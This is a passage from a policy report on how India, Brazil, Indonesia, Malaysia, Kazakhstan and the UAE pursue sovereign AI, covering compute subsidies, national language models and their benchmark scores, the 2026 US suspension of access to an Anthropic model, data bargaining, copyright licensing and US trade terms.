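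The chips will also age, and Indian users in 2031 may not want GPUs from 2026. If the market price fell by 20% a year, a government that bought its hours year by year would pay a third less than one that fixed the price for five years. The fixed price would look much better if chips ran short or supply from the United States were cut. In effect, the government is buying insurance against those events, and the cost of that insurance depends on how well it chooses the hardware.

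The government has also ordered one machine that it will own outright, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second). It will run in a government data centre in Delhi. AIRAWAT and an older machine connected to it have a combined peak of 0.41 exaflops for AI work.

### What the state gets back

The companies that build models with the subsidy keep the intellectual property. In return, the state gets some access to the results and, in at least one case, shares in the company.

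In 2025 Sarvam said it would release its subsidised models under permissive licences, after Indian entrepreneurs asked why taxpayers were paying for closed ones, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar described the subsidy as "compute-for-equity". The government received debentures, a kind of loan, that must convert into shares. In June 2026 it expected them to convert into a 1–2% stake during a funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

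At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore is about $11 million, so the state would already have a gain on paper. If the government paid the whole bill, as the reported 100% subsidy would imply, it spent $28 million and would at best break even. Public accounts of the terms differ. A Press Information Bureau note from February 2026 describes support for model builders as up to 25% of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity.

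Either way, the sums are small. Sarvam would have to become worth $60 billion for a 2% stake to cover the mission's ₹10,372 crore budget, and each new round of investment would dilute the stake unless the government put in more money. A holder of 2% also has little say in where the company trains its models, whom it sells them to or who acquires the company. If India wants a say in those decisions, it will have to write that into the subsidy contracts. Still, few governments that subsidise AI companies ask for any share, and taking one would matter more if one of the 20 selected projects became very valuable.

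### A supercomputer from Abu Dhabi

India is also getting computing capacity that it has not paid for. Ghosh (2026) reports in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* that Abu Dhabi's G42 has agreed to install a supercomputer in India. The chips come from Cerebras, an American company that makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. G42 has long been one of its main customers. In February 2026 the partners announced a capacity of 8 exaflops, several times that of the machine the Indian government has ordered, though companies measure exaflops in different ways.

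Indian data rules will apply to the machine, so India gets legal control without the capital cost. Indian users also get a supplier that is neither Nvidia nor an American cloud company. But India's position is weaker than an owner's, because G42 can decide whether to replace the machine when it ages and Cerebras can decide whether to keep supporting it.

If G42 sells a majority stake to American investors, the Indian machine may also come under the CLOUD Act. India could protect itself by having an Indian public body run the machine and hold the encryption keys. That would be easier to ask for before the machine arrives.

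### Brazil's R$23 billion

Brazil's government announced a much larger sum than India's. Its 2024 AI plan, *IA para o Bem de Todos* ("AI for the Good of All"), set out R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028, or about $4 billion at the time. Of this, R$13.8 billion was for innovation in companies and R$5.8 billion for infrastructure and AI development. The rest was for public services, training and regulation.

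More than half of the total, about R$12.7 billion, was credit from public lenders. Companies must repay loans, so the cost to the state is mostly the discount on the interest rate. If the lenders charged three percentage points less than the market, R$12.7 billion in loans would cost the state about R$380 million a year. The total also included about R$1 billion that private companies were to contribute. The R$23 billion is therefore the total Brazil hoped to mobilise, and a poor estimate of what the treasury would spend.

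The plan's most ambitious promise was a supercomputer among the world's five most powerful. At the typical American cost given earlier, the plan's whole infrastructure budget of about $1 billion would pay for a data centre of around 23 megawatts, less than a quarter of the size of G42's first licensed purchase. By 2025 Brazil had delivered something more modest, an upgrade to Santos Dumont, an existing research supercomputer near Rio de Janeiro, with money from the state-controlled oil company Petrobras.

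The sovereign cloud is further along because Brazil already had the organisations to run it. Two state-owned companies, Serpro and Dataprev, have long processed the federal government's tax and social security records. They now offer ministries cloud services from their own data centres, using technology from foreign vendors. Serpro's vendors include Amazon, Google and Huawei. This resembles the French S3NS described earlier, except that the state owns the operator. Brazil keeps the operating income and control over who can see the data, and pays the vendors for the software. Using several vendors also gives Serpro some practice in moving between them, which helps it more in negotiations than owning the hardware does.

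### Leaving it to companies, or buying a machine

Indonesia has left most of its computing to telecoms firms. Indosat, one of the country's largest mobile operators, and its subsidiary Lintasarta rent out Nvidia GPUs under the name GPU Merdeka ("merdeka" means independence). In 2024 Indosat and Nvidia also announced plans for a $200 million AI centre in Surakarta. The companies bear the losses if chips sit idle, and the Indonesian treasury has spent little. But the government has little say over prices or who gets the chips. Much of any profit would also leave the country, because Indosat's controlling shareholders are Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison.

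Malaysia has also relied on private companies, but on a larger scale. In December 2023 the conglomerate YTL agreed with Nvidia to build AI data centres worth $4.3 billion in the state of Johor. The government has found it harder to act on its own. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

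Kazakhstan instead bought a supercomputer, Alem.cloud, which opened in Astana in July 2025 with Nvidia H200 chips and a stated capacity of 2 exaflops. That is more capacity than the Indian government has ordered for itself. Presight, a subsidiary of G42, helped build the supercomputer. A country of 20 million people can more easily find one good use for such a machine than enough business to keep thousands of GPUs busy. However, Kazakhstan may have to wait for American permission again when it replaces the chips.

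## Do nationally funded models reduce dependence on foreign ones?

Most of India's computing subsidy has gone to companies that build language models, and several of those models are now public. India has gained some useful speech systems for Indian languages and engineers who can train a large model. But Sarvam 105B, the largest of the new Indian models, scored far below American and Chinese models that Indian companies can already use. In November 2026, Sarvam began selling access to the Chinese models.

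### Three ways to make a national model

A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and chooses everything else, including the training text and the tokeniser, which splits text into the short pieces (tokens) that the model reads. This is the most expensive method. Sarvam's 18 million GPU-hours would have cost about $28 million without the subsidy. But the team can be small. According to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*, Sarvam had 30 to 40 people working on its models, about 15 of them on the language models. The developer still needs foreign hardware. Sachdeva notes in *From Proposals to Products* that all the models chosen for the IndiaAI Mission train on imported GPUs.

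A cheaper method is to download an open-weight model and continue its training on a lot of local text. In 2023 the Brazilian company Maritaca AI did this with Meta's first LLaMA models to make Sabiá, a family of models for Portuguese. It used no more than 3% of the computing used to train the originals. Three per cent of Sarvam's hours would be 540,000, or about $860,000 at the same price. The developer gets the original model's general knowledge almost free, but usually keeps its tokeniser and has to accept its licence. When a better base model appears, the developer has to repeat most of the work.

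Fine-tuning costs least, but it changes how a model responds more than what it knows. Running 64 H100 chips for a week would cost about $17,000 at Sarvam's price, and paying people to write example questions and answers could easily cost more.

The tokeniser is one good reason to train a model from scratch. Tokenisers designed mainly for English tend to cut Indian scripts into many small pieces, and customers pay by the token. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, another company in the IndiaAI Mission, launched its Chariot-1 models in November 2026 with a shared alphabet that uses 350 letters to represent 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts. The company reports that this needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokeniser, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). At the same price per token, that would cut a customer's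 bill by up to 60%. Chariot also reports 5% to 8% better performance on Indian languages from the same amount of computing. The alphabet is open source, so foreign developers could use it too.

### Whose weights are inside

The table lists the best-known national and regional models. Sabiá is a private product, and Switzerland's Apertus is there for comparison.

| Country or region | Model | Parameters | How its developers made it | Main languages |
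|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | From scratch | 22 Indian languages, English |
| India | Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | From scratch | 22 Indian languages, English |
| India | BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion | From scratch | 22 Indian languages |
| India | Chariot-1 | – | From scratch | Indian languages, English |
| UAE | Falcon H1 | Up to 34 billion | From scratch | 18 languages |
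| UAE | Jais 2 | Up to 70 billion | From scratch | Arabic, English |
| UAE | K2 Think | 32 billion | Fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | English |
| Indonesia | Sahabat-AI | 8 to 70 billion | Continued training Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese |
| Brazil | Sabiá (2023) | Up to 65 billion | Continued training Meta's LLaMA | Portuguese |
| Latin America | Latam-GPT | 70 billion | Continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 | Spanish, Portuguese |
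| Switzerland | Apertus | Up to 70 billion | From scratch | More than 1,000 |

Money explains much of the pattern. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, led the Latam-GPT project with partners across the region and reportedly had about $550,000 to spend, roughly 2% of the full price of Sarvam's computing. That was too little to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch.

The UAE could afford to train models from scratch, but it has alternated between doing so and building on foreign ones. In 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B from scratch with about 7 million GPU-hours rented from Amazon's cloud. Falcon H1, released in 2025, is less than a fifth the size of Falcon 180B. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, which started from a Chinese model, although G42 had by then removed its Chinese hardware.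 Its successor, K2 Think V2, starts from the university's own base model.

Other American partners have made similar choices. Consensus Drift found that only one national model project, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Alibaba's Qwen before 2025. Four more did so in 2025, one in each quarter. Two were in Thailand, one in the UAE and one in Uganda. Over the same period, European projects increasingly trained models from scratch instead of adapting ones from France's Mistral.

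A licence can also limit what a developer does with a base model. Sarvam released its two models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, and its 2025 terms for Llama 4 excluded companies based in the European Union. A country that builds on Llama has no guarantee that Meta will let it use the next version.

### The gap to the frontier

Sarvam describes its larger model as a top-tier performer "within a narrow margin of frontier models". Sachdeva lists some of its published scores, including 90.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 98.6 on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. Those scores would be excellent for any model, but most strong models now do well on older tests like these, so the tests no longer distinguish the best models.

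Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself, averages about ten harder tests into its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the version released in January 2026 with a score of 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reported scores of 18 and 12 for the two Indian models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which is about the same size as Sarvam 105B, scored 33. China's GLM-4.7-Flash scored 30 with less than a third of the parameters.

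Results on individual tests are more useful to a buyer than the average. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of the tasks in a hard test of command-line work, while GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of similar size, completed 20.5%. Sarvam 105B also scored −60 on a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. That score means it got at least 60% of the questions wrong and at most 20% right. Sarvam's models usually guessed when they lacked the answer, which would be a serious fault in a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim, for example.

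Sarvam 105B did better on some multi-step tasks, beating GLM-4.5-Air 25 to 21. It is also cheap to run because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token, about 10 billion of its 106 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens. Both new Sarvam models were clearly better than the company's previous one, which it had adapted from a Mistral model and which scored 8.

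The leading models have improved a lot since April. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 53, and the best open-weight models, the Chinese GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 44, according to results reproduced by The Code. That puts Sarvam 105B 35 points behind the leaders and 26 behind the best open-weight models. The real gap is probably wider, because Artificial Analysis keeps making its tests harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 in June, but a newer release of it scored only 36 in September.

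By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis has no score for Sarvam 105B on the current version of the index.

India is now paying for larger models. Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity and work on biological molecules, and BharatGen has a trillion-parameter model on its roadmap. Making a model ten times larger would not by itself close the gap, because training data and methods matter at least as much as size. GLM-4.7-Flash did better than Sarvam 105B with far fewer parameters.

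The UAE did better in a July 2026 index of sovereign models by Counterpoint, a market research firm, which ranked Falcon H1 first. According to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*, Counterpoint judged models on government-led ownership, how much of the model the country had built itself, depth in the local language and how widely people use it. The ranking does not measure how well the models work. The leading Emirati and Saudi models came out ahead of those from India, France and Switzerland. France probably ranked lower because Mistral is a private company.

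### Do national models lead in local languages?

The Artificial Analysis index tests models in English, so a model that does badly on it could still be the best choice for Tamil or Javanese. Sarvam makes this claim about its own models for Indian languages. Sachdeva reports that in comparisons on Indian texts, people preferred Sarvam's answers to those of rival models about 90% of the time. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, published by India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), says that Sarvam's systems for reading documents and producing speech beat Google's Gemini and ChatGPT on tests relevant to Indian languages. These are Sarvam's own results, and a developer has an advantage when it chooses the questions and the rival models.

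Older evidence points the other way for text. In 2024 AI4Bharat, an Indian research group that Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar had helped to start, published MILU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 11 Indian languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, answering more than 70% of the questions correctly. General multilingual models beat those fine-tuned for particular Indian languages, which did little better than guessing. Sarvam's current models are much stronger than the Indian ones in that study, but foreign models have improved too. Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, acknowledges that foreign models now handle Indian languages better, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

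A national developer may have a better chance of competing in speech. India has 22 officially recognised languages and thousands of dialects, and hundreds of millions of people still use simple phones that make typing to a chatbot impractical. Recordings of Marathi or Odia speakers are harder to collect from abroad than text on the internet. Chariot-1 includes a speech model for English and ten Indian languages. A company that wants a voice service in Odia could combine it with a language model from a foreign developer, so it would not have to buy the whole system from Indian suppliers.

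### Who uses them?

India's models have some paying customers. Sarvam has deals to provide customer service in several languages for SBI Life Insurance and voice systems for Tata Capital, a lender. Gnani.ai, which also builds models under the IndiaAI Mission, says it serves more than 200 companies and handles tens of millions of voice interactions a day. Tech Mahindra is building a Hindi model for schools, starting with physics.

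There is much less evidence that public services use the models. Sachdeva found little sign in early 2026 that ministries or industries had adopted the new models on a large scale, and little public data on how many developers used them through AIKosh, the government's platform for sharing models and data. India publishes far more about the subsidies than about what people do with the results.

Hemant Mohapatra, whose firm Lightspeed has invested in Sarvam, told Business Today that Indian companies' spending on AI ranged from tens of millions of dollars to the low hundreds of millions at most. Banks and government bodies often have to keep data in India, which helps a local supplier. Elsewhere, Mohapatra said, Indian firms don't win contracts by default and have to beat the big cloud companies in technical trials.

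Kumar says that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. If Sarvam supplied all of India's tokens, at three trillion a day and $0.04 per million, it would take in about $44 million a year, which Mistral earns in about six weeks. India's total bill is larger because better models sell for much more, but a cheap national model can supply the whole market and still earn little.

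### Sarvam's Chinese catalogue

On 17 November 2026 Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India risked becoming a "digital colony". "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to exporting cotton and importing cloth under British rule. That day Sarvam opened Token Factory, which lets developers use several models on chips in India. These include Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma and Chinese models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM families, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026).

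An online backlash followed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), with critics asking why a company that had received public money to develop Indian models was selling Chinese ones. Kumar replied that Sarvam had used the subsidised GPUs to train its own model and ran the others on hardware it had bought privately. The government accepted this on 25 November, when S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said it had found no misuse, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He added that AI companies need revenue, that other start-ups had proposed similar services and that the government itself used open-weight models because they kept data in the country.

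Krishnan said he based his conclusion partly on what Sarvam had told the ministry, and he did not mention an audit. A simple audit would compare the GPU-hours Sarvam received with the models it trained.

Token Factory does address Raghavan's complaint about exporting data. An Indian bank's questions go to China if it uses DeepSeek's own service, but they stay in India if it uses a copy of the model on Sarvam's chips. DeepSeek then gets neither the data nor any money from the sale.

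Keeping data in India does not make it safe. *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan) reports that criminals now charge around $1,000 a terabyte for prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models. Some of the data included passwords and details of banks' internal systems. India has no mature security standard for such companies, and the paper favours policy that supports hundreds of firms in areas like security over a few chosen model builders.

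The dispute also shows that Sarvam expects its customers to want models besides its own. It would have less reason to offer eight or so others if its own were good enough for most customers. Sales figures by model would be the best available test of whether Indians choose to use the subsidised model, and the government could require Sarvam to publish them.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Supporters of national models respond persuasively that a weak model nobody can switch off may be worth having if foreign companies or governments can withdraw access to better ones.

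Nationally funded models can reduce dependence on foreign ones. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. That September Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were more than half owned by firms from China and other countries it does not support.

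The biggest case came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for everyone that evening because it had no quick way to exclude only foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government cited national security and seemed to be worried about a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem minor and said other public models could do the same things.

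Washington lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

Indian companies rely on Claude, and Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT firm, has agreed to provide it to 50,000 of its employees. Krishnan, in Washington on 25 June for a meeting of the Pax Silica group, asked how the United States would treat access in future. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, as the news agency ANI reported in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He was assured that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners", but he did not mention a written commitment.

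The next such order could be easier to enforce against foreigners alone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider controls that check users' nationality. In June, American customers also lost the models and had the same interest as Indian customers in getting them back. If companies can tell the two groups apart, American customers will no longer share that interest.

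### Would a downloaded model do as well?

The June order affected only two models. On 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 60 and noted that it was unavailable. Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could still use, scored 56, and GPT-5.5 scored 55. If the US government had barred foreigners from using all of these models, a company in Bangalore could still have downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44. Sarvam 105B, which had scored 18 in April, would have been far from the best replacement for Claude.

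Even countries that the United States tries to isolate can use open-weight models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports that Iran relies mainly on adapted open-source models. By July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had also come within three points of the score of Fable 5, which Washington had restricted, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

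Open-weight models carry their own risks, however. The same month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Sarvam sells access to a later Kimi model. If the United States sanctioned Moonshot, Sarvam's copy would still work, but Sarvam might have to choose between offering it and keeping its American suppliers and customers.

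The table compares the two kinds of insurance.

| What goes wrong | A downloaded open-weight model | A national model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| An American company or government withdraws a closed model | Still works, and is usually the stronger substitute | Still works |
| Foreign developers stop publishing weights | Still works but becomes outdated | The country can train a new version if it keeps paying for the computing |
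| Washington sanctions a Chinese developer | Still works but may create legal trouble | Should be unaffected |
| Imports of advanced chips stop | Runs until the existing chips wear out | Runs until the existing chips wear out, but a new version is hard to train |

Running a downloaded model locally also requires enough chips in the country. Qwen3.8, one of the larger open-weight models, has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 2,400 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 30 chips. With working memory, one copy might need 40, which would cost about $620,000 a year at the pre-subsidy price in India's subsidy scheme. Serving many users would require many copies, but India has thousands of listed GPUs sitting idle. Sarvam 105B would fit on two chips, which makes it attractive for a district office or a military base with little hardware.

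The case for a national model as insurance depends mostly on the second and third rows of the table. The Chinese companies that publish the best weights do so for commercial and political reasons that could change, and India, which has a disputed border with China, has more cause to worry about that than Brazil does. If they stopped, the valuable asset would be the team that can train the next model. Keeping 15 to 40 engineers in practice requires giving them a real model to build from time to time, but it doesn't require 20 separate projects or every ministry to use the result.

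A country that wants this protection could also prepare for the more likely events for less money. It could keep copies of several open-weight models from different countries, test its important systems on them every few months and pay for enough chips to run them in an emergency. In June, a company that had done this could have moved its work within a day or so.

### What Switzerland gave away

Apertus shows that a government can benefit from a model without trying to control it. Its Swiss developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages, with around 40% of the data not in English. Sarvam published its model's parameters, but the Swiss team also published its training data, its code and versions of the model from different stages of training, all for anyone to use. Researchers elsewhere can therefore repeat the training or change the method, which they cannot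 do with Qwen or Llama. The developers also left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text.

In its developers' own tests in 2025, the 70-billion-parameter model came close to the best models with similarly open data and matched some open-weight models of its size. It is small beside today's leading open-weight models. Repeating the training every year would cost about $16 million each time at the price of Sarvam's computing.

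Apertus gives other countries some protection, though it may give Switzerland no bargaining power. An Indonesian team could continue training it on Javanese text without permission from the American, Chinese or Swiss government, and could check what went into it. For a government that mainly fears losing access, an open model from a small neutral country may be the cheapest protection, provided that someone keeps paying to update it. Indonesia could help fund those updates for much less than it would cost to train its own model.

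## Can data and access to users be traded for better terms?

Few middle-income countries can build a model as good as the American and Chinese ones, but all of them have people who produce text, speech and medical data and who use chatbots. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam complained that India exports data and imports intelligence, implying that India could charge for its data. So far it has earned very little by doing so. AI companies have spent far more on winning Indian users, and most of the benefit went to those users because the companies made their deals with mobile operators, not with the government.

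### Three assets under one name

People use the word "data" for at least three assets, which have different buyers.

| Asset | Who wants it | What they can use instead | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and speech for training models | Model developers | The public web, machine translation, text generated by other models | Quickly, once the first copy is out or someone publishes a similar collection |
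| Records held by the state (health, courts, identity) | Drug companies, insurers, banks, makers of medical and legal software | Other countries' records for general uses, but little for local diseases or local law | Slowly; a long medical history can become more useful with time |
| Access to a large market of users | Chatbot and cloud companies, advertisers | Users in other large, open markets | It does not wear out, but a threat to close the market weakens as people come to rely on the service |

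A government can only bargain with something it can withhold. Developers can collect Hindi text from websites without the Indian government's permission, so its refusal to sell them text would at most cause some delay and loss of quality. Hospitals and ministries, however, control their records. They can let a company analyse the records on a government computer and take away only the results, as researchers do under permits from Findata, Finland's health data agency. The government can then charge for the same records many times, whereas it may be paid only once if it hands over a copy.

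A government can also close its market. In June 2020 India banned TikTok, which had around 200 million users there, along with 58 other Chinese apps. Indian users lost little because they could switch to similar video services from Google and Meta. They would lose more from a ban on American chatbots, unless they were happy with Chinese ones.

### Free subscriptions for India

India has more than 900 million internet users, most of them under 24, and some of the world's cheapest mobile data. China, the only market of similar size, restricts foreign services, according to the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*. In 2025 three American companies competed for Indian users by giving away plans that people elsewhere pay for.

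From July, Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, offered a free year of its Pro plan, listed at ₹17,000, to all of the roughly 360 million customers of the Indian mobile operator Airtel. Google then offered 18 free months of Gemini AI Pro, marketed at ₹35,100, to customers on certain 5G plans from Reliance Jio, Airtel's larger rival. From 4 November, OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. These terms come from BestMediaInfo's *Why Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT are free in India* (2025), which called the offers a land-grab.

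The companies gained users quickly. India became the largest market by daily users for ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India*. India's share of Perplexity's daily users worldwide rose from 7% to more than a third in a year. But only 20% of Perplexity's monthly users in India opened the app on a given day in November, compared with 46% for ChatGPT, so its giveaway seems to have attracted many people who rarely used the app.

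The companies also get data from people's conversations, including questions in Indian languages that would be hard to collect elsewhere. Tarun Pathak, an analyst at Counterpoint, told the BBC that the plan was "to get Indians hooked on to generative AI before asking them to pay". He thought that even 5% of free users subscribing would be a significant number.

It would not be much money yet. Suppose 100 million people took the free year of ChatGPT Go and 5% then paid the Indian price of ₹399 a month. OpenAI would earn

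5 million × ₹399 × 12 ≈ ₹2,390 crore a year, or about $275 million.

That is about 1% of its annualised revenue in early 2026. In the bargaining formula, losing India would do little damage to OpenAI's outside option today, although investors who value the company on its growth might consider the loss more serious. The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026, so OpenAI will soon know how many Indians are willing to pay.

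India's open market made the offers possible. The BBC noted that they would have been harder to roll out in the European Union or South Korea, where AI rules are stricter. India passed a data protection law in 2023 but only published the detailed rules in November 2025, and most of the obligations start in May 2027. Until then the government has little legal control over what the companies do with the conversations.

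The government could have asked for something before the offers began, such as computing time for Indian researchers or anonymised conversations for local developers. It would have had more bargaining power then than it will in a few years, when millions of voters use these services every day. But free access to good AI tools may be worth more to Indians than anything the government could have obtained, and the companies might have offered less if asked for something in return.

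### A compulsory licence for training material

India has gone further than most countries in planning to charge for text, music and other works. In April 2025 the commerce ministry's department for industry, known as DPIIT, which oversees copyright, set up a committee on AI. The committee published the first part of a working paper on 8 December 2025. It rejected a free exception for AI training, which large technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). (The helpdesk is an EU service for small firms.)

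The committee proposed a system that would work as follows:

1. An AI developer may train on any copyrighted work that it can lawfully access, without asking the owner. It would still have to pay for a subscription to read articles behind a paywall.
2. The owner cannot refuse. Publishers would have no way to opt out, as The Hindu's *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) reported.
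3. The developer pays nothing while it gathers data and trains the model. It owes royalties once it sells the model or services based on it.
4. The government sets the royalty rates, and courts can review them.
5. A single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), collects the money and distributes it to copyright owners, including those who are not members.

A start-up would not need a legal department to negotiate with thousands of publishers, and would owe nothing until it had income. But publishers would lose the right to refuse, which is their main source of bargaining power. A newspaper with a unique archive in Tamil would receive whatever the system allotted it, even if a developer would have paid much more.

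The amount India could collect depends heavily on which revenue counts. A 1% royalty on the $275 million in the ChatGPT Go example would raise $2.75 million a year. The same rate on OpenAI's worldwide revenue of $25 billion would raise $250 million, though OpenAI would surely object to paying Indian authors a share of revenue earned outside India.

The licence would also depend more on access to India's users than on its authors' copyright. Copyright law is territorial, and a developer can train its models in another country. India can make a foreign developer pay mainly because the developer wants to do business there. A charge on everyone who sells AI in the country starts to look like a tax, an objection the legal scholar Arul George Scaria raised in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026). Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, sat on the committee and dissented from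 the proposal, according to The Hindu.

The proposal is not law. The ministry extended its consultation into February 2026. An official had promised a second paper, on whether copyright covers AI-generated works, within about two months of the first, but in October *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that it had still not appeared.

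Meanwhile the Delhi High Court ruled in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. In *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, Srinivas and Vinu (2026) called the ruling a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. Court rulings matter to the ministry's plan because developers have no reason to support a compulsory fee if they can train without permission, but might welcome one if they fear losing in court.

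Brazil has considered a similar payment. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill that is mainly about safety but would also make developers pay for the copyrighted works they train on.

### Keeping data at home

Many governments have tried to gain from data by restricting where it goes. The strictest data localisation rules require companies to store and process data only inside the country. Milder rules require a local copy or allow transfers only to countries the government trusts.

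India's central bank has one of the strictest data storage rules. In 2018 it ordered payment companies to store full records of Indian transactions only in India. In 2021 it stopped Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from signing up new customers because they had not complied. All three eventually satisfied the bank, which lifted its ban on new Mastercard customers after eleven months.

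This is good evidence that a large country can enforce such a rule, but weaker evidence that the rule brought investment. In 2019 Mastercard announced that it would spend another $1 billion in India over five years, partly on processing payments locally. But India is one of the fastest-growing payment markets in the world, so Mastercard might have spent much of the money anyway.

Indonesia, by comparison, loosened its rule. From 2012 it required companies that provided public services online to have a data centre in the country, but in October 2019 it dropped this requirement for most private companies. Google opened a cloud region in Jakarta in 2020 and Amazon in 2021. Both had announced their plans under the old rule, which may have encouraged them, but they went ahead after the change. Malaysia has no general localisation rule, yet the state of Johor has become the fastest-growing data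 centre hub in South-East Asia.

Localisation may also force local companies to use a more expensive or less capable service. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated in 2014 that an economy-wide localisation rule would reduce GDP by 0.8% in India and 0.7% in Indonesia. These figures come from a model of rules that neither country adopted, so they are only a rough guide. The benefit is small because most of the money spent on a data centre goes on imported chips.

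Cloud and AI companies now often store data locally because customers ask for it. OpenAI began offering business customers storage in India in 2025, when India had no general rule requiring it. A 2018 draft of India's data protection law would have made companies keep a copy of all personal data in the country, but the final law lets companies send it to any country the government has not restricted.

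None of these cases shows an AI company charging less or sharing technology in exchange for data. Data localisation is more useful for giving regulators and courts access to records. That is a good reason to require it for payments or health data, but it will not bring in much money.

### What American trade deals rule out

The United States regards many of these policies as trade barriers. Since 2025 it has negotiated "agreements on reciprocal trade", in which other countries accept limits on digital rules and taxes, among many other conditions, and the United States applies a set tariff to their exports. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), a comparison by the American technology industry association CCIA, covers at least ten of these agreements.

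The table gives the main terms for Indonesia and Malaysia. The quotations come from the texts in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026) and the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

| | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfers | "ensuring the transfer of data by electronic means across trusted borders" | "ensuring the cross-border transfer of data by electronic means across trusted borders" |
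| Digital taxes | None that "discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact" | The same |
| New digital trade deals that threaten essential US interests | Must "communicate with" the United States first | Must "consult with" the United States first |
| Signed | 19 February 2026 | 26 October 2025 |
| In force? | Not by October 2026 | Not ratified by spring 2026 |

The tax clause allows a tax on all AI subscriptions at the same rate, whoever sells them, because such a tax does not discriminate. A tax only on companies with more than, say, $1 billion in worldwide revenue might discriminate "in fact", because nearly all the companies paying it would be American.

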